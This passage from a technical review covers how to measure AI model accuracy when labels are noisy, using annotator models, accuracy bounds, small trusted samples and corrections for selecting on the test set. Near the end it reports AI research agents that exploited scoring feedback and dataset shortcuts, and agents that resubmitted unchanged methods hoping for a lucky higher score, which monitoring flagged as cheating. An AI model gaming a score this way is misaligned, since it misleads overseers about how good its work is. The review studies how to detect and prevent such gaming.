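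A student that chooses the detailed answer on such a pair may have made a mistake or may have learned the minority's preference. Researchers can't tell which from one item, but across many items they can check whether the same annotators keep agreeing with the student. If the student departs from the majority on 100 pairs that ten annotators split 7 to 3, 30% of the annotators' labels will match its choices in either case. Those matching labels should be spread across all ten annotators if the student is simply making mistakes, but nearly all of them will come from the same three if it has learned the minority's preference. This check requires a record of who gave each label, so it can't be done with a dataset that stores only the final label.

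Forcing annotators to choose also hides ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a 60–40 split between two answers is compatible with any proportion of ties. For example, 60% of people might prefer A and 40% prefer B, or 30% might prefer A, 20% prefer B and half have no preference. Their model lets annotators report ties and assumes that each reaches their own verdict, so the result can preserve disagreement within a group. It still does not represent an annotator whose minority taste is consistent across items.

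*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows how hard it can be to tell error from disagreement. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. All nine models departed from the majority on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test. About half of their wrong answers there were "contradiction", which was the reference label for only 16.5% of items. The models may share a mistake, or they may apply a stricter definition of contradiction than most people do.

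### One label or the whole distribution

A single label is the right target when a true answer exists, because the spread of votes then mostly reflects mistakes. It can also be reasonable on preference questions, since a chatbot usually has to give one answer and a developer may legitimately decide to serve the majority of a stated group. Estimating a distribution precisely also takes many annotators. If 7 of 10 annotators prefer A, the 95% margin of error on that 70% is about 28 percentage points, and with 100 annotators it is still about 9.

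Some of the reported benefits of training on distributions may simply come from better majority labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that collecting more votes often changes the majority label, so accuracy may improve even if the distribution itself adds nothing. After controlling for this effect, the study still found that models trained on human distributions were uncertain where people were uncertain.

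The main argument for keeping the distribution is that a single label discards information a model can learn. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that training on vote shares reproduced the spread of human answers more closely, with little or no loss of accuracy. On a set of hard images, accuracy was 78.1% with distributions and 78.5% with single labels, a difference well within the variation between runs.

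The scoring rule should depend on whether a model is meant to predict the majority answer or represent how annotators split. Crediting a model with the share of annotators who chose its answer still rewards giving the majority answer. If 70% of annotators chose A and 30% chose B, a model that always answers A scores 0.70, while one that answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise scores 0.58 on average. To reward a model for representing the split, researchers can use the squared difference between its probabilities and the vote shares, one of the measures in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026).

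Changing the measure can overturn a weak-to-strong result. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A on an item, and the weak supervisor gives A a probability of 0.50, the student 0.75 and the ceiling model 0.99. The student and the ceiling model both match the majority. But the squared differences from the vote share are 0.04 for the weak supervisor, 0.0025 for the student and 0.084 for the ceiling model, so the ceiling model is the worst of the three and PGR is not meaningful. The ceiling model is overconfident because it was trained on single labels. A fair test would train it on vote shares too, and would score the models against vote shares from different annotators. The same 2026 study did this by training on 80 annotators and testing on another 20.

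### Superhuman ratings of classroom teaching

A model can agree with annotators better than they agree with one another and still have learned the wrong thing. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of mathematics lessons in about 50 American schools. The 63 human raters had passed certification exams and met every two weeks to standardise their scoring, but their ratings of the same lesson correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect of teaching. Hardy trained encoder language models to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts. The encoders correlated more strongly with a human rater than another human did on all 13 aspects.

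This is less impressive than it sounds, because each person's rating contains random error. The correlation between two people is lowered by both their errors, while a model's correlation with a person can be lowered by that person's error alone. If two raters correlate at 0.27 and their errors are independent, a model that perfectly predicted what their ratings have in common would correlate with each of them at √0.27, or 0.52. On teachers' explanations, the encoders reached 0.46, which is well above the human figure but below 0.52.

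Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers rather than differences between lessons, parts of lessons or raters.

| Aspect of teaching | Correlation, human with human | Correlation, encoder with human | Teacher's share of variation, human ratings | Teacher's share of variation, encoder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
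| Correcting students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Precision of mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The encoders' ratings of explanations contained no detectable information about which teachers explain well. Hardy suggests that the encoders had learned speech patterns that go with high ratings but do not reflect explanation quality. However, the encoders rated precision of language better than the human raters did, by both measures.

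Hardy also used a model, related to Dawid and Skene's, that describes each rater by two numbers, harshness and inconsistency. Comparing harshness towards Black and White teachers revealed racial bias, which was worst in ratings from prompted GPT models. All the encoders showed racial bias on the same aspect of teaching, for which fewer than 1% of the training labels had the top rating.

Hardy estimates that, for some aspects of teaching, an administrator who watched two lessons with help from several encoders could give ratings as dependable as those of two administrators who each watched five. Adding the GPT ratings, however, would have made human ratings less reliable. The GPT ratings date from 2023, so this result may not hold for current models. Hardy advises against using even the encoders in practice yet.

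Better statistics cannot show whether raters reward good teaching. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that researchers should judge educational labels partly by whether using them improves learning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared leading language models' ratings with how much students learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and their shared biases were often negatively related to student learning.

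## Small trusted samples and bounds on accuracy

Latent class and annotator models need to assume something about how labellers err to produce a single accuracy figure. Without such an assumption, the reference error rate limits a model's true accuracy to a range, but this range is often too wide to show whether a student beats its ceiling model. A few hundred trusted labels can narrow it.

### What the error rate alone allows

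On a yes/no test, rearranging the identity *m* = *a* − *e* + 2*j* gives *a* = *m* + *e* − 2*j*. An audit can supply *e*, but the researcher does not know the shared error rate *j*. It must lie between 0 and *e*, so

$$m - e \;\le\; a \;\le\; m + e$$

If the reference's error rate *e* is 0.05, a student with a measured accuracy of 0.84 has a true accuracy between 0.79, if it repeated all of the reference's errors, and 0.89, if it repeated none. Very high scores narrow the range a little. A student that scores 0.97 disagrees with only 3% of the labels, so it must have repeated at least two fifths of the errors, and its true accuracy is at most 0.98.

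Comparisons between models are less certain, because wrong labels can change the gap between two models by up to 2*e*. With *e* at 0.05, a measured lead of 2 points is consistent with any true difference from −8 to +12 points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives the same limit for AI models that judge other models. It points out that leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so a judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right ranking.

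Counting the items on which the two models differ can tighten this range, and it requires no true labels. Suppose the models give different answers on 6% of items. If one model leads by 2 points, that 6% splits into 4% where the leader matched the reference and 2% where the other model did. Even if the reference is wrong on all of the 4%, the true difference is −6 points rather than −8.

For PGR, a small error rate is enough to cause trouble. In the running example, the measured scores are 0.66, 0.78 and 0.82, and PGR is 0.75. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the true PGR could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. At 4% the range is 0.25 to 1.5, and at 8% the true gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model could be zero, so PGR could take any value. (The extremes require the models to differ on enough items.)

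### Assumptions that narrow the range

Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data confine it to a range that more data of the same kind could not narrow to a single value. Obradović applied this idea to medical tests with an imperfect reference, assuming that the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known at least approximately.

Obradović applies his method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that its manufacturer evaluated against a laboratory PCR test in 460 people with symptoms. PCR was positive for 117 of them, and the rapid test detected 99 of those, or 84.6%. Obradović assumed from earlier studies that PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections. If so, 130 people were infected, and PCR missed 13 of them. The rapid test was positive for only five of the people who tested negative by PCR, so it detected at most five of those 13. It therefore detected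 between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, or 76.1% to 80.0%, which is below the published 84.6%.

The range is this narrow because the assumed errors all run in one direction and the rapid test rarely contradicted a negative PCR result. Obradović's hypothetical example, with errors in both directions, gives a wider range. If the reference is wrong on 10% of each class and agrees with the new test on 90% of each class, the new test's sensitivity and specificity could both be as low as 80% or as high as 100%.

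An assumption about shared errors can tighten the bounds. Obradović formalised the "tendency to wrongly agree", which medical researchers had used loosely. Under this assumption, when the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This is plausible for two COVID-19 tests that use swabs from the same part of the body, since neither can find a virus that the swab missed. In the hypothetical example, the assumption lowers the upper limit from 100% to 90%. On a yes/no benchmark, it means that *j* is at least half of *e*, so true accuracy cannot exceed measured accuracy.

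Assuming which of the two models repeats more of the reference's errors may be enough to bound the true gap between a student and its ceiling model. A ceiling model trained on labels from the same source as the test labels probably repeats at least as many of them as the student does. If so, a student with a measured lead of 2 points has a true lead of between 2 and 12 points. The assumption would be wrong if a model similar to the weak supervisor had produced the test labels.

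All these ranges depend on *e*, which is an estimate. Obradović's method takes a set of plausible error rates and combines the ranges they imply. A cautious benchmark researcher can likewise use the upper end of an audit's confidence interval for *e*.

### Bounds from several weak labels

Some researchers have no reference labels, only cheap ones from keyword rules, crowd workers or other models. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) calculates bounds on a classifier's accuracy for this case. Researchers can observe how the classifier's answers relate to the cheap labels and estimate how those labels relate to the truth, but they never see the classifier's answers alongside true labels.

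Suppose that when an item's cheap labels are "yes, yes, no", there is an 80% chance that the true label is "yes", and that the classifier says "yes" on 70% of such items. The classifier could then be right on anywhere from 50% to 90% of them, depending on how much its "yes" answers overlap with the true ones. Averaging each of these limits over all patterns of cheap labels gives lower and upper bounds on overall accuracy, known as Fréchet bounds.

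The range between the bounds is narrow when the cheap labels nearly determine the true label, but it can be very wide otherwise. On a set of news articles with four topics, the bounds were 42% and 90%, and the classifier's actual accuracy was 76%. In an experiment on spam comments, Maia Polo and colleagues started with cheap labels from three prompts to one language model, and the bounds were of little use. Adding five informative labels narrowed the range and moved it upwards, but adding labels unrelated to the truth did not.

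The method also needs a model of how the weak labels relate to the truth. Researchers usually fit this model without true labels, much as in latent class analysis, so errors that the labellers share can distort it. Maia Polo and colleagues proved that a small error in the model causes at most a proportionally small error in the bounds. The width of the bounds accounts for uncertainty about how the classifier's errors relate to the labellers' errors, but not for a wrong estimate of the labellers' reliability.

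### Correcting a large score with a small sample

Trusted labels on a random sample of items remove most of this uncertainty, because they reveal how often the model and the reference are wrong together. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions, building on older methods from survey sampling. For a benchmark, the cheap measurement is whether the model matches the reference label. The researcher scores the model against the reference on every item, measures on the trusted sample how far this score is from the truth, and subtracts the difference:

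$$\hat a = m_{\text{all}} - (m_{\text{trusted}} - a_{\text{trusted}})$$

Here *m*<sub>all</sub> is the model's measured accuracy on the whole test, and the other two terms are its measured and true accuracy on the trusted sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the term in brackets the rectifier.

Take a yes/no test of 10,000 items on which a student has a measured accuracy of 0.84. A perfect judge labels a random 400 of them, with these results:

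| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 324 | 32 |
| Student wrong | 32 | 12 |

The student matches the reference on 324 + 12 = 336 of these items, or 84%, and is correct on 356, or 89%. The rectifier is −0.05, so the corrected accuracy is 0.84 − (−0.05) = 0.89.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 trusted items. The reference misjudges the student on 44 of them, 32 in one direction and 12 in the other, so the standard error is

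$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11 - 0.05^2}{400}} \approx 0.016$$

If the researcher wanted the student's accuracy on all possible items of this kind, sampling error in the other 9,600 items would raise the standard error to about 0.017. But the judge's 400 labels alone also give an estimate of 0.89, with a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11/400), again about 0.016, so the 10,000 reference labels have not improved the estimate.

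The correction does not help here because the reference is wrong on 11% of items, the same rate as the student. If the reference were wrong on 2% of items, independently of the student, the standard error would be about 0.008, half of what the trusted labels alone would give.

With a worse reference, the correction can be less precise than the trusted labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adjusting how much the large set counts:

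$$\hat a = a_{\text{trusted}} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{trusted}})$$

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the reference. The best value depends on how closely agreement with the reference correlates with correctness, which the researcher can estimate from the trusted sample. In the example, the best value is about 0.45. The estimate stays at 0.89, but the standard error falls to 0.013, as if the judge had labelled about 560 items instead of 400.

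The trusted items must be a random sample, or have known selection probabilities, because a judge who sees only disputed labels will miss errors that the model and the reference share. The judge must also be right, because the correction will leave in place any of the reference's mistakes that the judge repeats.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues proved a bound that shows the gain in this example could not have been much larger. If *ρ* is the correlation across items between a model's true score, right or wrong, and the score a cheaper judge would give it, then no unbiased estimate can be worth more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times the number of trusted labels it uses. In the example *ρ*² is about 0.30, so even with unlimited reference labels, the 400 trusted labels would be worth at most about 570.

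Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, *ρ*² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best double the value of the trusted labels. Reference labels can serve as the judge. On a yes/no test, their agreement with the true score is their accuracy, so the condition becomes 0.5 ≤ 1 − *e* ≤ *a*. The example just meets this condition, because the reference and the student are both right on 89% of items.

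With more than two options, a judge can be wrong about the answer and still correctly mark the model wrong, so agreement may exceed the judge's accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the trusted items are a uniform random sample and that the estimate uses only the items' scores, not their content.

The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the trusted labels could be as useful as up to ten times as many labels used without the judge. But a judge that often agrees with the truth does not necessarily reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items, and a judge marks a random 95% of the model's answers correct. The judge will agree with the truth on 90.5% of items but provide no information about which answers are right.

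In experiments on MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts raised the gain, to slightly above two for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but not above two for a model better than the judge. These models date from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem depends on relative accuracy, so it applies equally to a newer model whose judge is no better than the model.

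The limit matters most for students that may be more accurate than their reference labels. If a reference is wrong on 10% of items, its labels can at most double the effective size of a trusted sample for any student that is right on at least 90%.

Estimates can avoid the limit by using other information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in the estimate the rates at which a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and can let those rates vary between kinds of output. Any extra precision then depends on the information about those rates being correct.

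Choosing which items to check can save more trusted labels when comparing a student with its ceiling model, because on a yes/no test only the items on which the two differ affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose they differ on 1,500 of 10,000 items, and a judge checks a random 400 of those and finds the student right on 220. The student's estimated lead is 0.15 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A random sample from the whole test would need about 2,700 trusted labels to reach the same precision.

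Trusted labels may be most useful where the cheap judge is worst, because they do not depend on it. In the experiments of Zhang and Martinez, some judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. For these judges, adding human labels for 10% of items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 27.3 to 4.0 points. For judges that clearly separated right from wrong answers, the estimate was already within 2.5 points of the true share, and the labels changed it little.

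### Answers that a machine can check

Trusted labels can also come from automated checks. A chess engine can search a position, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, and a computer can run a program. These checks take little enough compute to apply to every item, so researchers can measure *e* and *j* directly instead of estimating them from a sample.

Each check covers a precise claim, which may not be the one the researcher cares about. A valid formal proof may prove a statement that does not capture the original problem, and faulty tests in coding benchmarks reject working programs.

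Recchia, Mangat and colleagues combined machine checks with expert review in parts of *FindTheFlaws*, their collection of long solutions with marked errors. For the programming problems, they had a language model insert bugs into working programs and kept only those that then failed the original tests. Two programmers reviewed each solution. On 32 of about 650 problems, the reviewers disagreed with each other or with the test-based label, and a computer science lecturer made the final decision. Recchia and colleagues also removed two problems because the correct output depended on the Python version.

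Their questions on Lojban, an invented language, show that an exact check can still be disputed. Each question paired a sentence that a computer parser had accepted as grammatical with a scrambled version. One of the two expert reviewers objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that neither sentence was correct. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the relevant rule and that the official answers were clearly better than the alternatives.

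### Planted flaws

Researchers can also plant known errors. For mathematics and science questions, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 alter a step in correct solutions by experts, then reviewed the results by hand. From one set of 187 expert solutions, 95 passed this review. Four of the altered solutions still reached the right final answer, so a test that checked only final answers would have marked them correct. For the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, experts rewrote most of the flawed drafts to make the errors harder to notice.

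Naming an error was harder than noticing that a solution was flawed. On the medical questions, a clinician correctly classified 58% of solutions as sound or flawed, but described the same error as the reference in only 34% of the flawed ones. Some models that were about equally good at spotting flawed solutions differed much more in how often they named the flaw. A language model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error, so some of these differences may reflect that model's biases.

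The medical errors were GPT-4's own mistakes, not planted ones, and the answer key for these questions was itself in doubt. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question, and on 97 of them neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues set these 97 aside as unreliable. Most of the 319 were questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the key, so 30% is a poor estimate of the full benchmark's error rate. The clinicians may also have been wrong, or may have followed British practice where the key followed American practice.

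A set of planted flaws cannot replace a random trusted sample in the correction formula, because it measures how a judge handles errors that someone chose to plant. Those errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones in the benchmark. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its judge.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

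On some hard questions, no single expert knows the answer, but many experts can reject an answer in their own field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements, called complementary labels.

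For each multiple-choice question, the researcher picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one wrong option, and the researcher records whether the model chose it. With *K* options, a wrong answer from the model will coincide with the ruled-out option one time in *K* − 1. If the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share *v* of the questions, its estimated accuracy is therefore

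$$\hat a = (K-1)\,v - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues calculated that matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* complementary labels, which is about 3.4 in this example and would be about 10 with ten options. Of 1,000 four-option questions, about 250 should get a "yes" from the specialists, which gives an ordinary label, and the other 750 should produce a complementary one. Together these are worth about 470 ordinary labels.

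The estimate is unbiased only if the option is chosen at random and the specialists make no mistakes. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they might pick the most obviously wrong option. A good model would never choose that option, so its estimated accuracy would be 100% even if it made other errors. If specialists wrongly reject the correct option 5% of the time, the estimate from complementary labels in the 85% example falls to about 81%.

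Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and used the estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents. For weak-to-strong research, the method could provide trusted scores on questions that no one person can answer. It doesn't help with yes/no items, because ruling out one answer establishes the other.

### Deciding when to ask an expert

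Many evaluation projects collect several cheap labels per item and send only the difficult items to an expert. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* calls the cheap labels silver and the expert labels gold, and proposes a method for dividing a fixed budget between them. Asking the expert too late lets wrong labels through, while asking too early wastes expert time.

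Because the decision to ask the expert depends on the labels collected so far, the items the expert labels are not a random sample, and a simple average over them would be biased. The paper combines both kinds of label in an estimate that approaches the true value as the data grow, under what it describes as mild conditions. It reports better labels and more reliable evaluations than existing methods on several datasets.

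If all the cheap labellers make the same mistake on an item, it looks easy and may never reach the expert. As with disputed labels, the remedy is to give every item at least a small, known chance of expert review.

### From checkable tasks to other tasks

The formulas for bounds and corrections apply to any subject with true labels, but the values put into them do not transfer between subjects, because the error rate and the shared errors depend on who made the labels and how. For example, a student trained on chess moves cannot learn annotators' taste for long answers. PGR varied widely between the language, chess and preference tasks of Burns and colleagues, so its value on one task poorly predicts its value on another.

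Using a judge is also likely to save more trusted labels on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies when judging is about as hard as answering, and they note an exception for tasks where judging is much easier. Running a program is usually easier than writing it, but assessing a legal argument or a long piece of medical advice may be as hard as producing one.

Recchia and colleagues found that the models best at finding errors in programs were not always the best in other fields. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the strongest on programming but did unusually poorly on law. Recchia and colleagues consider it an open question whether training models to check each step of a mathematical solution will help them find errors in medicine or law, where the steps are less clear.

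Tasks with checkable answers are more useful for ruling out correction methods than for validating them. A researcher can deliberately corrupt known labels, for instance by favouring longer solutions, and see whether a method recovers the true scores. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on preference data, but one that passes still needs to be checked against a random sample of trusted labels from the preference task itself.

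## Choosing training methods by their score on imperfect labels

The corrections and bounds above suit a model chosen before anyone saw its score. Researchers usually train many students, score each one on the test set, adjust the method and keep whatever does best. This turns the test set into a tuning set, and the winning score is likely to be too high. Part of the excess is luck on those test items and would disappear on new ones. Another part can come from matching mistakes in the reference labels, which would persist on new items labelled by the same annotators.

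### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose a researcher trains 100 students by the same method, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the training data. Even if all 100 are equally accurate, their scores will differ because each gets different test items right. On average, the best of the 100 scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above their mean. If the standard error of the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.05, reporting only the best run adds about 0.125. A method with a PGR of 0.50 would appear to reach about 0.625, and one with a PGR of 0.90 would appear to reach about 1.025, which is above its ceiling.

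A standard error of 0.05 is realistic. In the running example, the measured gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model is 16 points, and a 1,000-item test would give this standard error if any two of the students disagreed on about 13% of the items.

The excess grows slowly with the number of runs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) puts it at 1.03 standard errors for the best of 4 runs and 1.77 for the best of 16.

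Only luck that differs between runs can affect which student wins. All the students answer the same items, so an unusually easy test raises every score without helping any one student win. Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured this effect in *Winning by Peeking*, using their own program, which tries dozens of models on a dataset and reports the best test score. The standard error of a single model's accuracy implied that picking the best score would inflate it by up to about 1.3 points, but the actual inflation reached only 0.27. When they corrected their comparison with two rival programs, their program's share of wins fell from 59% to 34%. Choosing on the test set explained only about 5 of those 25 points, and most of the rest came from their program running past its time limit.

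If the runs differ in real quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let *s*² be the variance of the runs' true scores and *σ*² the variance due to luck. If both are roughly normal, the winner's expected lead over the average run is

$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

Hu and Tang tested this formula on Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and adopted the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. With 16 test items, the winner's real lead over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the task and model. By the end of a run, the score on these reused items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 reused items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

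### When wrong labels guide the choice

Random label errors shrink the score differences that come from real differences in accuracy but leave the noise about the same, so luck has more influence on which run scores best. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variance in scores when every label is correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, luck's share rises to about 61%, and the run with the best score is, on average, less accurate than the run that would score best on correct labels.

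Shared errors are a bigger problem. Measured accuracy is *a* − *e* + 2*j*, so the method with the highest score is the one with the highest *a* + 2*j*, and a method can get the highest score by raising the shared error rate *j*. The table compares two methods in the running example, where 10% of the reference labels are wrong.

| | *a* | *j* | *m* | True PGR | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
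| Method A | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.84 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 |

Method B is worse but scores higher. If its extra shared errors come from a habit of the annotators, a researcher who checks the result on new items labeled by the same annotators will find that B scores higher again.

There is some evidence that better models match more wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled items, larger models agreed with the original labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a case in which scores on noisy labels would have selected the worst of the models compared. That classifier was 65.8% accurate on clean labels and 46.5%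 accurate on noisy ones.

Chen and colleagues argued that even a small set of noisy labels is enough for choosing between models, but their theorem does not cover errors such as a preference for long answers. They also pointed out that in many earlier experiments, researchers had tuned their methods on 10,000 images with clean labels, which nobody would have if all the labels were noisy.

According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), most studies of label noise report either the best test accuracy reached during training or the average over the last few passes through the data. Both require access to the test set. The paper adds a more realistic measure, the test accuracy at the point in training when accuracy on a separate set with noisy labels is highest.

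### Stopping at the best test score

In a similar comparison in 2023, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its test accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. This sometimes happened well before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best test score raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping where the student best matched held-out weak labels, a method that needs no reference labels.

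Burns and colleagues used the best stopping point only to measure overfitting. Much of the gain from stopping there may be real, since a student that has copied fewer errors is better. But they used the same labels to choose the stopping point and to score the result, and they noted that noise may have made their best scores slightly too high. Scoring the chosen version on new items would have separated the real gain from the effect of noise.

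### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, Wen and colleagues took repeated scoring much further by having nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to raise PGR on a set of chat preferences. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction and worked in its own workspace, but the agents shared findings and code.

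The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had tuned four earlier methods by hand, and the best of these reached 0.23.

The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined other items from those two datasets with items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to see whether methods worked on a different kind of data. The agents had no direct access to the training or test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time.

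One of their methods, which reached 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's model of annotators. It treats each weak label as a noisy report of the true label, estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary with features of the item, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then repeats the estimate using the student's predictions.

The agents also exploited the scoring feedback and shortcuts in the datasets in ways none of the researchers had predicted. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that did this.

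Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the legitimate methods worked on new tasks, which were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where it relied on the untrained student's poor judgements. The researchers allowed each method's settings to be retuned on the new tasks, so these scores may also reflect some selection.

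Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and preference data. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But the technical report identifies it as the method that had reached 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking the larger model for its preferences, and they suspect that they failed to draw them out properly.

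### What the 0.97 supports

Lucky seeds alone cannot plausibly explain the agents' lead of 0.74 over the human-tuned methods. With a standard error of 0.05, the best of a million equally good runs would be expected to exceed their mean by only about 0.24. But feedback can do more than pick out lucky runs, because a series of scores carries information about the test labels. The best method's transfer to mathematics is therefore better evidence of its usefulness than the lead is, especially since the labels there presumably rest on checkable answers rather than annotators' taste.

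Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems where a score measures success. Anthropic adds that the result does not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Both warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The researchers' remedy is to let agents search across several datasets and then test their methods on entirely new ones. A different test set for the same task was not enough, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on that set.

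Testing on new datasets guards against luck and against tricks that work on only one dataset. It protects less against shared label errors, because a second preference dataset may come from annotators with the same habits. Wang and colleagues list detailed guidelines and a training course among the ways to improve preference labels, but such careful annotation may make the remaining errors more uniform by teaching annotators the same mistakes.

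Wen and colleagues report no correction for label errors in the preference data, although Land and Bikel's audit flagged suspect items in both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Such errors could have raised or lowered the measured PGR of 0.97. The ceiling model trained on HelpSteer labels, so it may repeat those annotators' mistakes on the HelpSteer part of the test, which would make the measured PGR too low. The agents kept the methods whose students best matched the test labels, including any incorrect ones, which would make it too high. Label errors that the weak supervisor also makes have little effect on PGR when it is this close to 1.

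A small overlap in errors would be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose the measured gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model were 16 points, as in the running example, and one model shared the reference's errors on 1% more of the items than expected if their errors were independent. If that model were the student, the true PGR would be about 0.85. If it were the ceiling model, the true PGR would be about 1.11, meaning the student had actually outperformed the ceiling model.

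### Keeping the final score honest

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a stricter design. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents wrote up each method before seeing its result. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they never saw the test items. The researchers chose among the leading methods using a benchmark hidden from the agents. They then ran an automated audit that they had not used to choose any method, and models trained with the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every comparison.

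Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the best search score as "biased upwards" even with these precautions, because it is the highest of roughly 150 scores. Their monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 runs for cheating. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

A weak-to-strong study needs a similar final test, kept unused until the search is over. The researchers should then score the chosen student, the weak supervisor and the ceiling model on it once. The test also has to be large. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a reported gain but left individual estimates off by about 6 points, which would be an error of nearly 0.4 in PGR if the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model were 16 points. If several methods remain, using the final test to choose between them would bring the bias back. Zhang, Zhou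 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose fixing the shortlist first, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of items so that one part weights the candidates and the other scores them. Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty from the choice.

The labels for the final evaluation should come from a different source than the labels used in training and in the search. They could come from different annotators with different instructions or, better, from trusted experts who label a random sample of items. This removes the advantage of a student that has learned to match the mistakes in the search labels, and of a ceiling model that trained on those mistakes.

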